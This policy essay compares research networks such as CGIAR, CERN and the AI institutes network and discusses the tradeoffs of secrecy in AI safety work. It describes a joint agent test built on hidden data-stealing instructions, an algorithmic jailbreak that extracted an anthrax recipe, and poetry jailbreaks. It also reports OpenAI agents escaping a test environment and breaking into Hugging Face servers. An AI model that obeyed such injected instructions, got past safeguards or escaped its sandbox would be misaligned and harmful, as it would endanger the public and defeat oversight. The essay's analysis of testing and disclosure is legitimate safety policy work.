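CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, is organised more like the proposed AI federation. Governments, foundations and development agencies created it in 1971 to support four existing centres. It now has more than a dozen, which are based in different countries and have traditionally had their own boards. The centres divide the work mainly by crop and region. The rice institute is in the Philippines, the maize and wheat centre in Mexico and the potato centre in Peru. Each breeds new varieties and sends seed to national programmes, which cross it with local plants.

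Evaluators have measured this network's results better than those of almost any other research network. David Raitzer and Timothy Kelley (2008) compared the benefits documented in published studies with everything the network had spent, and found returns of between $1.90 and $17.30 per dollar, depending on how strict they were about the evidence. Julian Alston, Philip Pardey and Xudong Rao later estimated a return of about $10 per dollar. Most of the benefits came from a few successes, above all improved rice and wheat and the biological control of an insect that attacks cassava. This fits the ten-lab calculation, in which most bets fail and one success pays for the rest.

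These figures are good evidence that international public laboratories can be worth their cost, but weaker evidence for federation, because the rice and wheat centres released their most famous varieties before CGIAR existed, with money mainly from the Rockefeller and Ford foundations. Crop yields are also easy to measure, whereas an AI network can't count the disasters its research prevented.

CGIAR's funding rules have caused more trouble than its science has. At first each donor chose which centres to support, the centres could spend most of the money as they saw fit, and the World Bank filled the gaps other donors left. In the 1990s donors tied more of their grants to particular projects, and the tied share of funding rose from about a third early in the decade to more than half ten years later. In *The CGIAR at 31* (2004), the World Bank's evaluators warned that this was drawing the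 centres away from long-term research that benefits many countries and towards local projects that individual donors favoured. If 70% of a centre's $50 million annual budget is tied, it can redirect only $15 million when a new crop disease appears.

A reform of CGIAR around 2010 created a common fund with three "windows". Money in Window 1 supports the whole network, Window 2 lets a donor choose a research programme, and Window 3 lets a donor choose a centre. Donors could still make grants directly to a centre, and much of the money was still earmarked. CGIAR reorganised its central management again in 2016. In 2019 its donors backed a plan called One CGIAR to bring the centres under unified governance, and some centres resisted losing control.

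CGIAR's repeated reforms reflect a conflict that any AI federation with several sponsors would also face. Donors want to decide where their money goes, but a network can move people onto an urgent problem only if someone other than the donors can redirect funds. A founding rule requiring, say, 30% of every member's contribution to go into an unrestricted common pool would settle the question while governments are most enthusiastic. CGIAR has found it much harder to persuade donors to give up control they already had.

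### CERN's machine and its experiments

CERN houses in one place the part of particle physics that countries cannot usefully divide among themselves. Its largest accelerator is a single 27-kilometre ring on the border of France and Switzerland. Member states fund it in proportion to their national income, and the founding treaty normally caps each state's share at a quarter of the total. Each member sends one scientific and one political delegate to the governing body. Hoos and Irgens count this arrangement among the reasons for CERN's success.

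The treaty has kept CERN's funding stable but does not guarantee it. Spain withdrew in 1969, partly over the cost, and came back in 1983. In 1996, while CERN was preparing to build its present accelerator, the members cut their contributions by several percent and CERN had to borrow. Members can also be slow to agree. In the 1960s several countries wanted to host the next accelerator, and the argument delayed the project until 1971, when the members agreed to build it next to the existing laboratory.

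The experiments are much more like a federation. About 180 institutes built and run ATLAS, one of the two large general-purpose detectors, and a similar collaboration runs the other, CMS. The institutes design and pay for components at home under agreements that are not legally binding, and universities or national laboratories employ most of the physicists. CERN has fewer than 4,000 staff of its own, while well over 10,000 visiting scientists use its facilities. Hoos and Irgens point out that these visitors take what they learn back to their own countries, which benefits every member.

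CERN's ATLAS and CMS detectors use different magnet designs, and separate teams analyse their data. In July 2012 both teams announced a new particle, later confirmed as a Higgs boson, at nearly the same mass. With only one detector, physicists would have needed much longer to rule out a fault in it. Building a second detector was expensive, but it added a smaller share to the total cost because CERN's members had already paid for the accelerator.

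Independent teams can still make the same mistake. In December 2015, both main detectors at the Large Hadron Collider showed a small excess of photon pairs at the same energy, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers about the particle that might have caused it. By August 2016, the excess had disappeared with more data. Two labs that each run hundreds of tests on an AI model will also sometimes find the same false pattern by chance, particularly if the second lab knows what the first one saw.

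### The international network of AI institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has no equivalent of CERN's accelerator or CGIAR's common fund. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its founding statement (2024), the network described itself as a "forum" and listed research, testing, guidance and inclusion as its priorities. Members planned to share results "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to each member.

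In December 2025 the network took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government announced both changes in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out safety, and the work has narrowed towards measurement. The members do not all want the same things from the network. CAISI (2026), the American member, wrote in February that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

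The network has published three joint tests. Britain, Singapore and the United States ran the first, a pilot, in November 2024. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes the second, a February 2025 exercise that covered cybersecurity and chatbot behaviour in ten languages. The third, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Its main aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

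### How the agent test worked

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members divided that third test. Britain led the part on cyberattacks, and Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. For Singapore's part, members supplied 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to steal data. The agents worked with simulated tools.

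Singapore ran the two agents, two other models judged their actions, and people at the institutes judged those actions again in their own languages. The larger agent behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one in about 23%. Safe behaviour included finishing a harmless task, so some failures came from incompetence rather than dangerous behaviour. With 156 tasks, a score of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and each combination of model and language had only one run.

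The findings about the automatic judges are more useful to other labs. The better judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and was usually more lenient. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A single institute that trusted such a judge would have missed many of these errors, and few institutes employ people who can read all nine languages.

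Members also checked one another's methods. Australia, Japan and South Korea reviewed Singapore's annotations of the English results. France noticed that the instructions required the judges to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew, and tried a simpler version on another model. South Korea changed the setting that controls how random a model's answers are and found no significant effect on safety. These checks were modest and required little of each member, but they are the kind a federation should do.

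The South Korean and Singaporean institutes then worked on their own to study a question that came out of the third joint test. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), they tested whether agents leak information during 12 routine office tasks, such as preparing for a new employee, when nobody is trying to trick them. A forum can thus lead to new research without a central budget if two members have the staff and the interest.

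### Who can repeat a test

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the reports on all three exercises to show what each institute did. Every institute that led an exercise also ran the models. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some tests too, but Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in any exercise. Kenya's researchers wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools for them, and Singapore ran the tasks.

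Adan and colleagues regard this as participation without control, because an institute that writes tasks for someone else to run can't decide what to test next or repeat the test after a model changes. But the arrangement has a reasonable defence, since running everything on one platform makes results comparable, and dividing labour is one of the reasons to have a network. Canada is rich and has strong AI researchers, so it may have preferred to contribute its languages. The documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

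The criticism is stronger when applied to checking. A member that can't run the model has to trust the lead institute's transcripts. It can correct a mistranslation or a wrong label, but it can't find out whether the software cut an agent off too early or whether the result would change on a second run. Giving Kenya and Canada query access to the same models for the next exercise would cost little, and they could then check results as well as contribute to them.

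### Seoul and Kimi K3

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first agreed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026, 20 months after the network's launch and around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The paper covers tests that a computer can grade, which new testing organisations are likely to run first. It advises testers to define what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, to make a serious effort to bring out a model's best performance, and to compare automatic grades with human judgements on a sample. It builds heavily on NIST's earlier draft guidance.

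The guidance doesn't cover how to build new tests or interpret results. It also excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of whether AI helps people do dangerous things, which are among the most important tests for safety. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members will work on agents next. At the same pace, guidance on agents would appear in early 2028, though it could come sooner because the members now have a process and the results of a joint test to start from.

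Two members working together can move much faster. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment a week later, four days before the company planned to let anyone download the model. They tested it on a simulated network attack and on 41 tasks that required turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software into working attacks. The most capable models gained full control in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 gained it in none. But Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, which suggests that it could break into a small, poorly defended company on its own if somebody gave it a way in.

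The assessment was fast but limited. Because of the way the company hosted the model, the institutes ran only some of their cyber tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single benchmark. The assessment also combines the British and American results, so readers can't tell whether the two institutes ran the same tests separately to check each other or just divided the work.

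### A secretariat, a common budget or neither

The network still appears to have no common budget or laboratory. Each member pays its own staff, and Britain's role as coordinator gives it no power to assign work. By the earlier definition, the network is mostly a forum whose members sometimes share a project. It has probably raised u, the share of results that people can use, by making tests easier to compare. But it has added little to the number of results, with only three exercises and one guidance document in two years.

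*Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes a secretariat that would align research plans, organise joint programmes and secure funding. Ten members would need 45 separate arrangements to work with one another in pairs, but only ten if each dealt with a secretariat. The IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* also discusses joint funding. A small common fund might be more valuable than a larger secretariat. If each of the ten members contributed £1 million a year, the £10 million could pay for about 15 technical staff at AISI's average cost. The network could assign them to repeat tests that members would otherwise run only once.

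Governments have so far preferred smaller steps. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). In November nine governments and nine companies signed the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which promises a public repository of non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format. Of the network's ten members, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed. A repository would let outsiders spot contradictions between labs, but it will contain few repeated tests unless somebody pays for them.

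### One centre or a distributed start

Hoos and Irgens want a single European centre modelled on CERN. They complain that the European Commission dilutes the term "CERN for AI" by using it for supercomputers scattered across Europe and a bundle of research grants. Their objection applies to any distributed version that keeps CERN's name without its concentration of people and equipment. CESAER, an association of universities, summarises their argument in *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), which calls for one research centre and more than distributed computing.

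Hoos and Irgens, who are mainly concerned with Europe's technological independence, are right that scattered projects rarely add up to a large one. For training a frontier model, ten computing centres with a tenth of the chips each are a poor substitute for one big centre. But safety teams that test models by query or study open-weight ones don't have to work in the same city, and CERN's own experiments depend on institutes that stayed where they were.

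Verhulst, in *Toward a Polycentric or Distributed Approach to Artificial Intelligence & Science*, considers the choice in light of the danger that a few companies will dominate AI. The same danger led the EU's scientific advisers to propose a distributed institute. A distributed start also has practical advantages. The AI institutes already have staff and sponsors, and some have agreements with companies, so they could begin a joint programme within months. If it failed, governments would not be left with an expensive building. Researchers with families or national security clearances could take part without moving abroad.

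Security is the best argument for a central site. Suppose ten labs each hold a copy of a company's unreleased model, and each has a 1% chance a year of having it stolen. The chance that at least one copy is stolen in a year is then almost 10%. Adding labs raises the chance of theft as well as the chance of a discovery, so companies would have good reason to refuse to share their models. The Centre for Future Generations, which prefers a central hub with a distributed arm, argues in its submission on RAISE, a planned European body, that a concentrated site can enforce strict security and different levels of access.

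A safety network could reach a similar design in stages. Its members would start by querying closed models and studying open-weight ones. They would build a secure central facility only when a company agreed to let outsiders examine a closed model's internals there. Researchers from the member labs could visit for a few months at a time, as physicists do at CERN. To keep checks independent, the facility would have to let two teams study the same model without seeing each other's results until both had finished.

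## What public and private labs are allowed to publish

Public labs do not always publish more than companies. A company can withhold a safety result for commercial reasons, but a government can make sharing one a crime. In both cases, other researchers cannot build on the result. Studies of wartime inventions and the human genome give some idea of how much later work is lost.

### An anthrax recipe at a public lab

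In spring 2026, four experts at AISI got a chatbot to give a step-by-step recipe for making anthrax at home. It refused their direct questions, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it answered. The New York Times described the test but agreed not to name the chatbot.

AISI keeps much of its work private, but anyone can request its unpublished results under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials can refuse on national security grounds, and the requester can then appeal to the Information Commissioner and a tribunal. A tribunal might release the number of models that gave instructions for making anthrax, but is unlikely to release the instructions themselves.

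An official could classify a research result from an American public lab, but under rules President Obama set in 2009, the official must judge that releasing it could damage national security. The rules forbid classifying information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. They also bar classifying basic research that has no clear connection to national security. A scientist with authorised access to the result can challenge the decision and appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies.

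Reading a classified result requires a security clearance and a work-related need to know. The developer's engineers, who are best placed to fix a flaw in a chatbot, may have neither. The classified cyber testing that President Trump ordered in June 2026 could run into this problem, because the NSA's director decides when developers see the results. Officials also have an incentive to classify too much, because releasing a dangerous recipe may end their careers and they will probably never hear about the research that secrecy prevented.

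### Restricted data and export controls

Nuclear research has a stricter rule. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, "restricted data" means information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special material they need, or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. A new result in these areas is secret from the start, without any official having to decide so, even if the person who worked it out has no connection with the government. In 2001 the Department of Energy applied the category to parts of a uranium enrichment method developed by a private Australian company, Silex Systems.

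In 1979 the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had used unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case about six months later, after other publications had printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether the Act's limits on publication were constitutional.

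AI research has no equivalent category. If Congress created one for methods of removing a model's safeguards, the restrictions would apply to companies as well as public labs, and much of the difference in what they may publish would disappear. The category would also be hard to define. A bomb design has few peaceful uses, but developers can learn which safeguards are weak from an experiment that shows how to remove them.

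Export controls matter more to a federated network than to a single lab. If an American researcher gives controlled technical information to a foreign colleague, US rules count that as an export to the colleague's country, even if the two share an office. The rules don't cover published research or most research that a lab intends to publish. A lab may therefore need a Commerce Department licence to send a result privately to a partner in Kenya, even if it could publish the same result without one. Most safety results would probably not need a licence, but a network that shares work in confidence would have to check.

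### The same finding at a company

If a company's own team had extracted the anthrax recipe, it could have told the engineers who train the model the same day. This is the main advantage of doing safety research inside a company. Sharing the result outside the company is harder, because employees sign confidentiality agreements and managers and lawyers decide what can be released. A researcher who disagrees can appeal to a more senior manager but not to an outside panel. Rivals whose models have the same flaw may not hear about it.

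University partners often face the same limits. Strauss and colleagues write that companies typically give academics tightly restricted access and require company approval before publication. They also argue that companies have economic reasons to play down findings that could hurt sales or attract regulators. They did not measure how many findings go unpublished, and nobody outside the companies could easily do so.

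| Where the finding is | Who decides on release | Where to appeal | Who can use it while it stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | The institute and its department | Information Commissioner, then a tribunal | The developer and some agencies |
| US public lab, classified | An authorised official | A panel of several agencies | Cleared people with a need to know |
| US restricted data | Secret automatically, until the Department of Energy declassifies it | A request to the same department | Cleared people with a need to know |
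| Company | Managers and lawyers | More senior managers | The company's own staff |

### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

Between 1940 and 1945, the US patent office put secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications, especially in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order stopped the office from examining the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or filing for a patent abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended.

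In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), the economist Daniel Gross used this episode to measure the effects of secrecy. He compared inventions that received secrecy orders with similar ones that did not, and followed the firms that had filed them. The orders kept inventions off the market and reduced the number of later inventions that built on them. The affected firms also moved their patenting away from the technologies where they had received orders, a shift that lasted until at least 1960, 15 years after most orders had ended. But the orders did achieve their purpose of keeping sensitive technology out of public view.

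The patent office kept secret the inventions with the most military value, and demand for these may have changed more than demand for other inventions when peace came. Patents also don't record knowledge that engineers passed on in other ways. Gross could not estimate the value of what Germany or Japan would have done with the inventions, so his results show the harm secrecy did but not whether its benefits outweighed that harm.

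The most important finding for an AI network may be the lasting change in what firms worked on. A researcher who loses two years of publications to a secrecy decision has good reason to choose a subject less likely to be kept secret next time. Some would also choose a different employer, since many scientists accept lower pay for the right to publish.

### How the Human Genome Project shared its data

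The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, was a federated network that published by default. Twenty centres in six countries sequenced human DNA, meaning they read the order of its chemical units, or bases. Their main sponsors were the US National Institutes of Health, the US Department of Energy and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, so most but not all of the money was public.

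At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, the leading centres and their funders agreed to put any assembled stretch of DNA longer than 1,000 bases into a public database within 24 hours. They also agreed that the sequence should be in the public domain, which discouraged centres from patenting it. No manager had to approve each release, so centres had to justify withholding data rather than releasing it. Funders could make the rule a condition of their grants. The rule caused friction in Germany, where there were plans to give companies early access to the data.

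The rule put the centres that followed it at a disadvantage, because anyone could analyse their data and publish before they did. In 2003 scientists and funders meeting in Fort Lauderdale asked users to let the producers of large datasets publish the first full analysis, but nobody could enforce this. Rivals also got the data for free. Celera, a company founded in 1998 to sequence the genome privately, combined the project's public data with its own.

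### Genes that Celera sequenced first

Celera let academics use its data for non-commercial research, but companies had to pay, and nobody could pass the data on. These terms stopped mattering for each gene once the public project had sequenced it too, and the project had sequenced all of them by 2003. Heidi Williams's *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013) uses this overlap to compare genes that Celera had held for up to about two years with genes that were public from the start.

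Williams counted 1,682 Celera genes and 2,851 others that the public project sequenced in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of about 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a trait or disease, compared with 2.1 for each of the others. About 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others were used in a genetic test. Initial differences between the two groups of genes could explain some of this gap, so Williams also compared individual genes before and after Celera's restrictions ended. Williams estimates that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

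The effects of these short, mild restrictions were still visible in 2009. But scientists who avoided a Celera gene may have worked on another gene instead, in which case total research fell by less than the study suggests. The estimate also leaves out a benefit of Celera's entry, after which the public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003.

Williams (2013) found that Celera's contracts, which limited who could use and share its human gene data, reduced follow-on research. Sampat and Williams (2019) later found that patents on human genes had, on average, no measurable effect on follow-on research. The results may differ because a patent has to describe the invention. If so, a safety method that a company patents and publishes would help later research more than one it keeps secret, even if others have to pay to use it.

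An AI network could copy the 24-hour rule for some of its output, such as new test software, scores on standard benchmarks and the results of failed experiments, which researchers seldom write up. It could not use the rule for everything, because a transcript of the anthrax test, unlike a stretch of human DNA in 1996, might help an attacker.

### Publication limits at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish. Current and former researchers said that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and that authors often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. One researcher said the company blocked a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might look like retaliation. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws and said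 it gives other developers time to fix the flaws before it publishes.

Even six-month publication delays add up when one group builds on another's work. If four organisations build on one another's results in turn, and each holds its paper for six months, the fourth result comes out two years later than it would have without the delays.

Contracts also limit what staff can say outside papers. In November 2026, DeepMind employees in London told The Washington Post that a broad non-disparagement clause, which most of them had signed when they joined, kept them from speaking publicly about AI risks. InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), which summarises the Post's report, describes a discussion group where dozens of staff debated the clause, some comparing it to Orwell's *1984*. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins,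 2026) describes growing frustration among staff. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google says it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has already changed its contracts for new ones. The researchers want it to change the old contracts too.

Google might well lose if it tried to enforce the clause against a real warning. British law cancels any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as reporting a danger to health and safety. But the law protects workers who go to a newspaper only under strict conditions. Few employees will risk their jobs to find out whether they meet those conditions, so the clause can keep people quiet even if Google never enforces it.

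### OpenAI before 2026

OpenAI had similar disputes two years earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what they could publish. Miles Brundage gave limits on publishing as one reason for leaving the company, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Both had left by the time they spoke, which made it easier to be frank but also gave them a reason to justify leaving.

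In June 2024, current and former staff of AI companies signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to suppress criticism about risks. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was too narrow because it mostly covers illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

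### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

The latest dispute at OpenAI is about how staff may talk to outside experts. In July 2026 the company revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed them both, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team.

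OpenAI said in a statement on 9 October that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It also said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company cited a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons, and did not link the decision to METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

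The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting work and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

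More details came out later in October. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The expert was Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found they had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. The three say they never shared confidential information outside the company. OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks, since police had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room.

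The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Disappearing messages are common among people who work on sensitive subjects, so they don't prove a leak, but they make it impossible to check the researchers' denial. Both sides could be partly right if OpenAI had a sensible rule that its safety staff didn't know applied to them. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that if normal conduct can become grounds for dismissal within a month, everyone at the company has to guess what is allowed. They also fear that OpenAI will use the case as a reason to give METR and other auditors less access.

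Making staff guess what they can share can reduce safety research, even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the employees it did. An employee who isn't sure what METR is allowed to see will show it less. It would take OpenAI very little effort to write rules on what staff can share, with whom and through which app.

Outside help for the three is limited. Twenty House Democrats sent OpenAI a letter with 11 sets of questions on 29 October, but OpenAI doesn't have to answer it. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to someone in the company with the power to act, but it doesn't cover conversations with outside researchers.

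They might have fared worse at a public lab, because passing classified details to someone without a clearance can lead to prosecution as well as dismissal. But classified documents are marked, so staff at a public lab would at least have known which ones they couldn't share.

### Antitrust law and private sharing

Companies that want to share safety work with one another also worry about antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree on prices, divide up markets or hold back output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the mere possibility of a lawsuit may deter companies, even if they would win in court. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators which kinds of safety coordination they would allow. The regulators' general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000, stopped applying later that year.

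The risk varies a lot with what the companies share. A description of a jailbreak reveals little about prices or plans, but a rival could learn from a detailed report on an unreleased model what the company will release and when. An agreement to pause development once a model crosses a danger threshold is the hardest case because it restricts output, even if the companies make it for good reasons.

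Antitrust law makes it harder for AI companies to share safety information, but it doesn't prevent them from doing so. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in March 2025 to exchange safety information, though Felstead notes that the public knows very little about how that exchange works. Companies may sometimes use antitrust law as an excuse not to share.

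An existing American law on joint research could serve as a model for a fix. Under it, companies that register a joint research project with the government pay only the actual damages if they lose an antitrust case, instead of three times as much. A company could also report a flaw to a public lab such as AISI, which could warn the other developers without revealing whose model had it. The companies would then not need to deal with one another, although AISI would have to avoid passing on business plans along with the warning.

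### When secrecy protects people

Some results should stay secret, at least for a time, though secrecy can delay other researchers. In 1974, IBM researchers designing a cipher for the US government discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking ciphers. They strengthened their design against it and, at the NSA's request, kept the attack secret. The cipher became the Data Encryption Standard, which banks used for decades. Academics independently discovered the attack around 1990, and IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed in 1994 that IBM had already known about it.

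For about 15 years, then, the public had a cipher that resisted an attack few people knew existed. But designers elsewhere didn't know they had to defend against it, and FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987, turned out to be badly vulnerable to it.

Between 1970 and 1974, three staff at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. GCHQ told nobody outside the intelligence world until 1997. American academics had meanwhile found and published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977, and secure internet shopping grew out of their version. Because of GCHQ's secrecy, a public lab's major discovery in computing contributed almost nothing to anyone else.

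AI labs must also choose whether to publish jailbreaks and methods for getting dangerous skills out of a model. Computer security came to favour disclosure because software companies usually fix a flaw once they know about it. But Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warn in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that AI researchers can't assume disclosure will lead to a fix. A company can patch its chatbot within days, but nobody can protect people against a new pathogen that quickly.

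### Publishing in tiers

A lab can publish some of its findings and restrict access to the rest. With the anthrax test, it could publish how it set up the test, what kind of attack worked and how often. It could give the algorithm and the prompts only to vetted researchers at other labs, who need them to check the result. The developer would get the full transcript in confidence, and biosecurity officials would judge whether the recipe would work.

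In 2025, Italian academics found that rewriting harmful requests as poems got past the safeguards of many models. They published the method and its success rate, which averaged 62% for hand-written poems across 25 models, but withheld the poems. Other researchers could still test the method, and attackers could still use it, but both groups had to write their own poems.

Invented figures can illustrate the benefit of publishing in tiers. Suppose that publishing the anthrax attack in full would save other developers $800,000 of work on their safeguards but raise the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in 10,000. The expected harm is $1 million, which exceeds the benefit. If the lab leaves out the prompts and the recipe, it might keep 80% of the benefit ($640,000) with a tenth of the expected harm ($100,000). That is a net gain of $540,000, compared with zero for complete secrecy.

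But if full publication raised the chance of disaster by only one in a million, the expected harm would be $10,000 and the lab should publish everything. The decision depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure well. Two careful people's estimates could differ by a factor of 100, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to one official, or to one manager whose product is at stake.

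Confidential reports also need a deadline, or a developer can ignore them. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days before it publishes. Such deadlines seem to work. Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) found that disclosure made software companies nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix for a reported flaw at any given moment.

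A public AI lab could promise to announce after 90 days that it had found a serious flaw, which model had it, and whether the developer had fixed it, without publishing the prompts. This would be more useful to customers than the Times article, which reported that a chatbot could explain how to make anthrax but did not name the chatbot. The announcements could also strain AISI's relations with the companies, which give it access voluntarily and may object to being named.

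Members of a network would have to agree on who can restrict a result and for how long. If any member could block a joint report, the most cautious or most embarrassed government would decide for all of them. A better rule would let a member restrict specific details for, say, a year if it gave written reasons. A panel from other member labs would then have to renew or lift the restriction. Some restrictions would have to last much longer. Developers can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so prompts that jailbreak it may stay dangerous for as long as anyone uses it.

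## Safety research at the nuclear weapons laboratories

A safety result is of little use if the people who control the product don't adopt it. The American nuclear weapons laboratories have dealt with this problem longer than any other public labs, because they both design dangerous products and research their safety. In 1972 Sandia, which designs the weapons' non-nuclear parts, worked out a design that would make an accidental nuclear explosion much less likely. In 1990 only about half of American nuclear weapons had it. Sandia had done the research without a market to pay for it, but its only customer, the armed forces, largely decided when to use the design.

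### How a weapon could go off by accident

In the 1940s and early 1950s, crews kept a bomb's nuclear core separate from the rest of the bomb until shortly before use. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) calls these weapons "separables". Later designs sealed the core inside a layer of conventional explosive. They were quicker to use, but a crash or fire could set off the explosive and scatter the core's plutonium, which can cause cancer if people inhale it. At worst, the accident could cause a nuclear explosion.

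To cause a nuclear explosion, a weapon's conventional explosive has to squeeze the core evenly, so it must go off at several points almost simultaneously. In an accident, it is more likely to start at a single point, such as where a piece of wreckage hits it. A weapon is "one-point safe" if detonation at a single point almost never causes a nuclear explosion. The 1968 standard allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that such a detonation produces a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT. The nuclear parts must meet this standard by design, without an added safety device.

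One-point safety doesn't help if stray electricity fires all the detonators together. Sandia's 1972 design puts the firing parts in a sealed region that electricity can enter only through two switches, called strong links. One closes when it receives a coded signal from the operator, and the other when it senses the motion of the weapon's flight to a target. A short circuit in a burning aircraft is very unlikely to close either switch.

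A severe fire could still destroy the strong links, so the sealed region also contains a weak link, a part the weapon can't work without, such as a capacitor. The weak link fails permanently at a lower temperature than the strong links, so the weapon is already disabled by the time the fire destroys them.

According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of three physicists led by Sidney Drell, tests showed that a single strong link fails less than once in 1,000 accidents. For two strong links, the chance is:

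1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

This holds only if no single event can defeat both, so the two links respond to different signals.

Sandia also developed permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. They protect against thieves and rogue officers, but not against fires. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the locks, but the locks had a president's backing, which the 1972 design lacked. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in June 1962, about two years after Sandia began work on them.

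### The 1968 criteria

In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A single switch prevented one of them from exploding at full power. In 1966 a bomber collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain, and in January 1968 another crashed near Thule in Greenland. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion, but both scattered plutonium.

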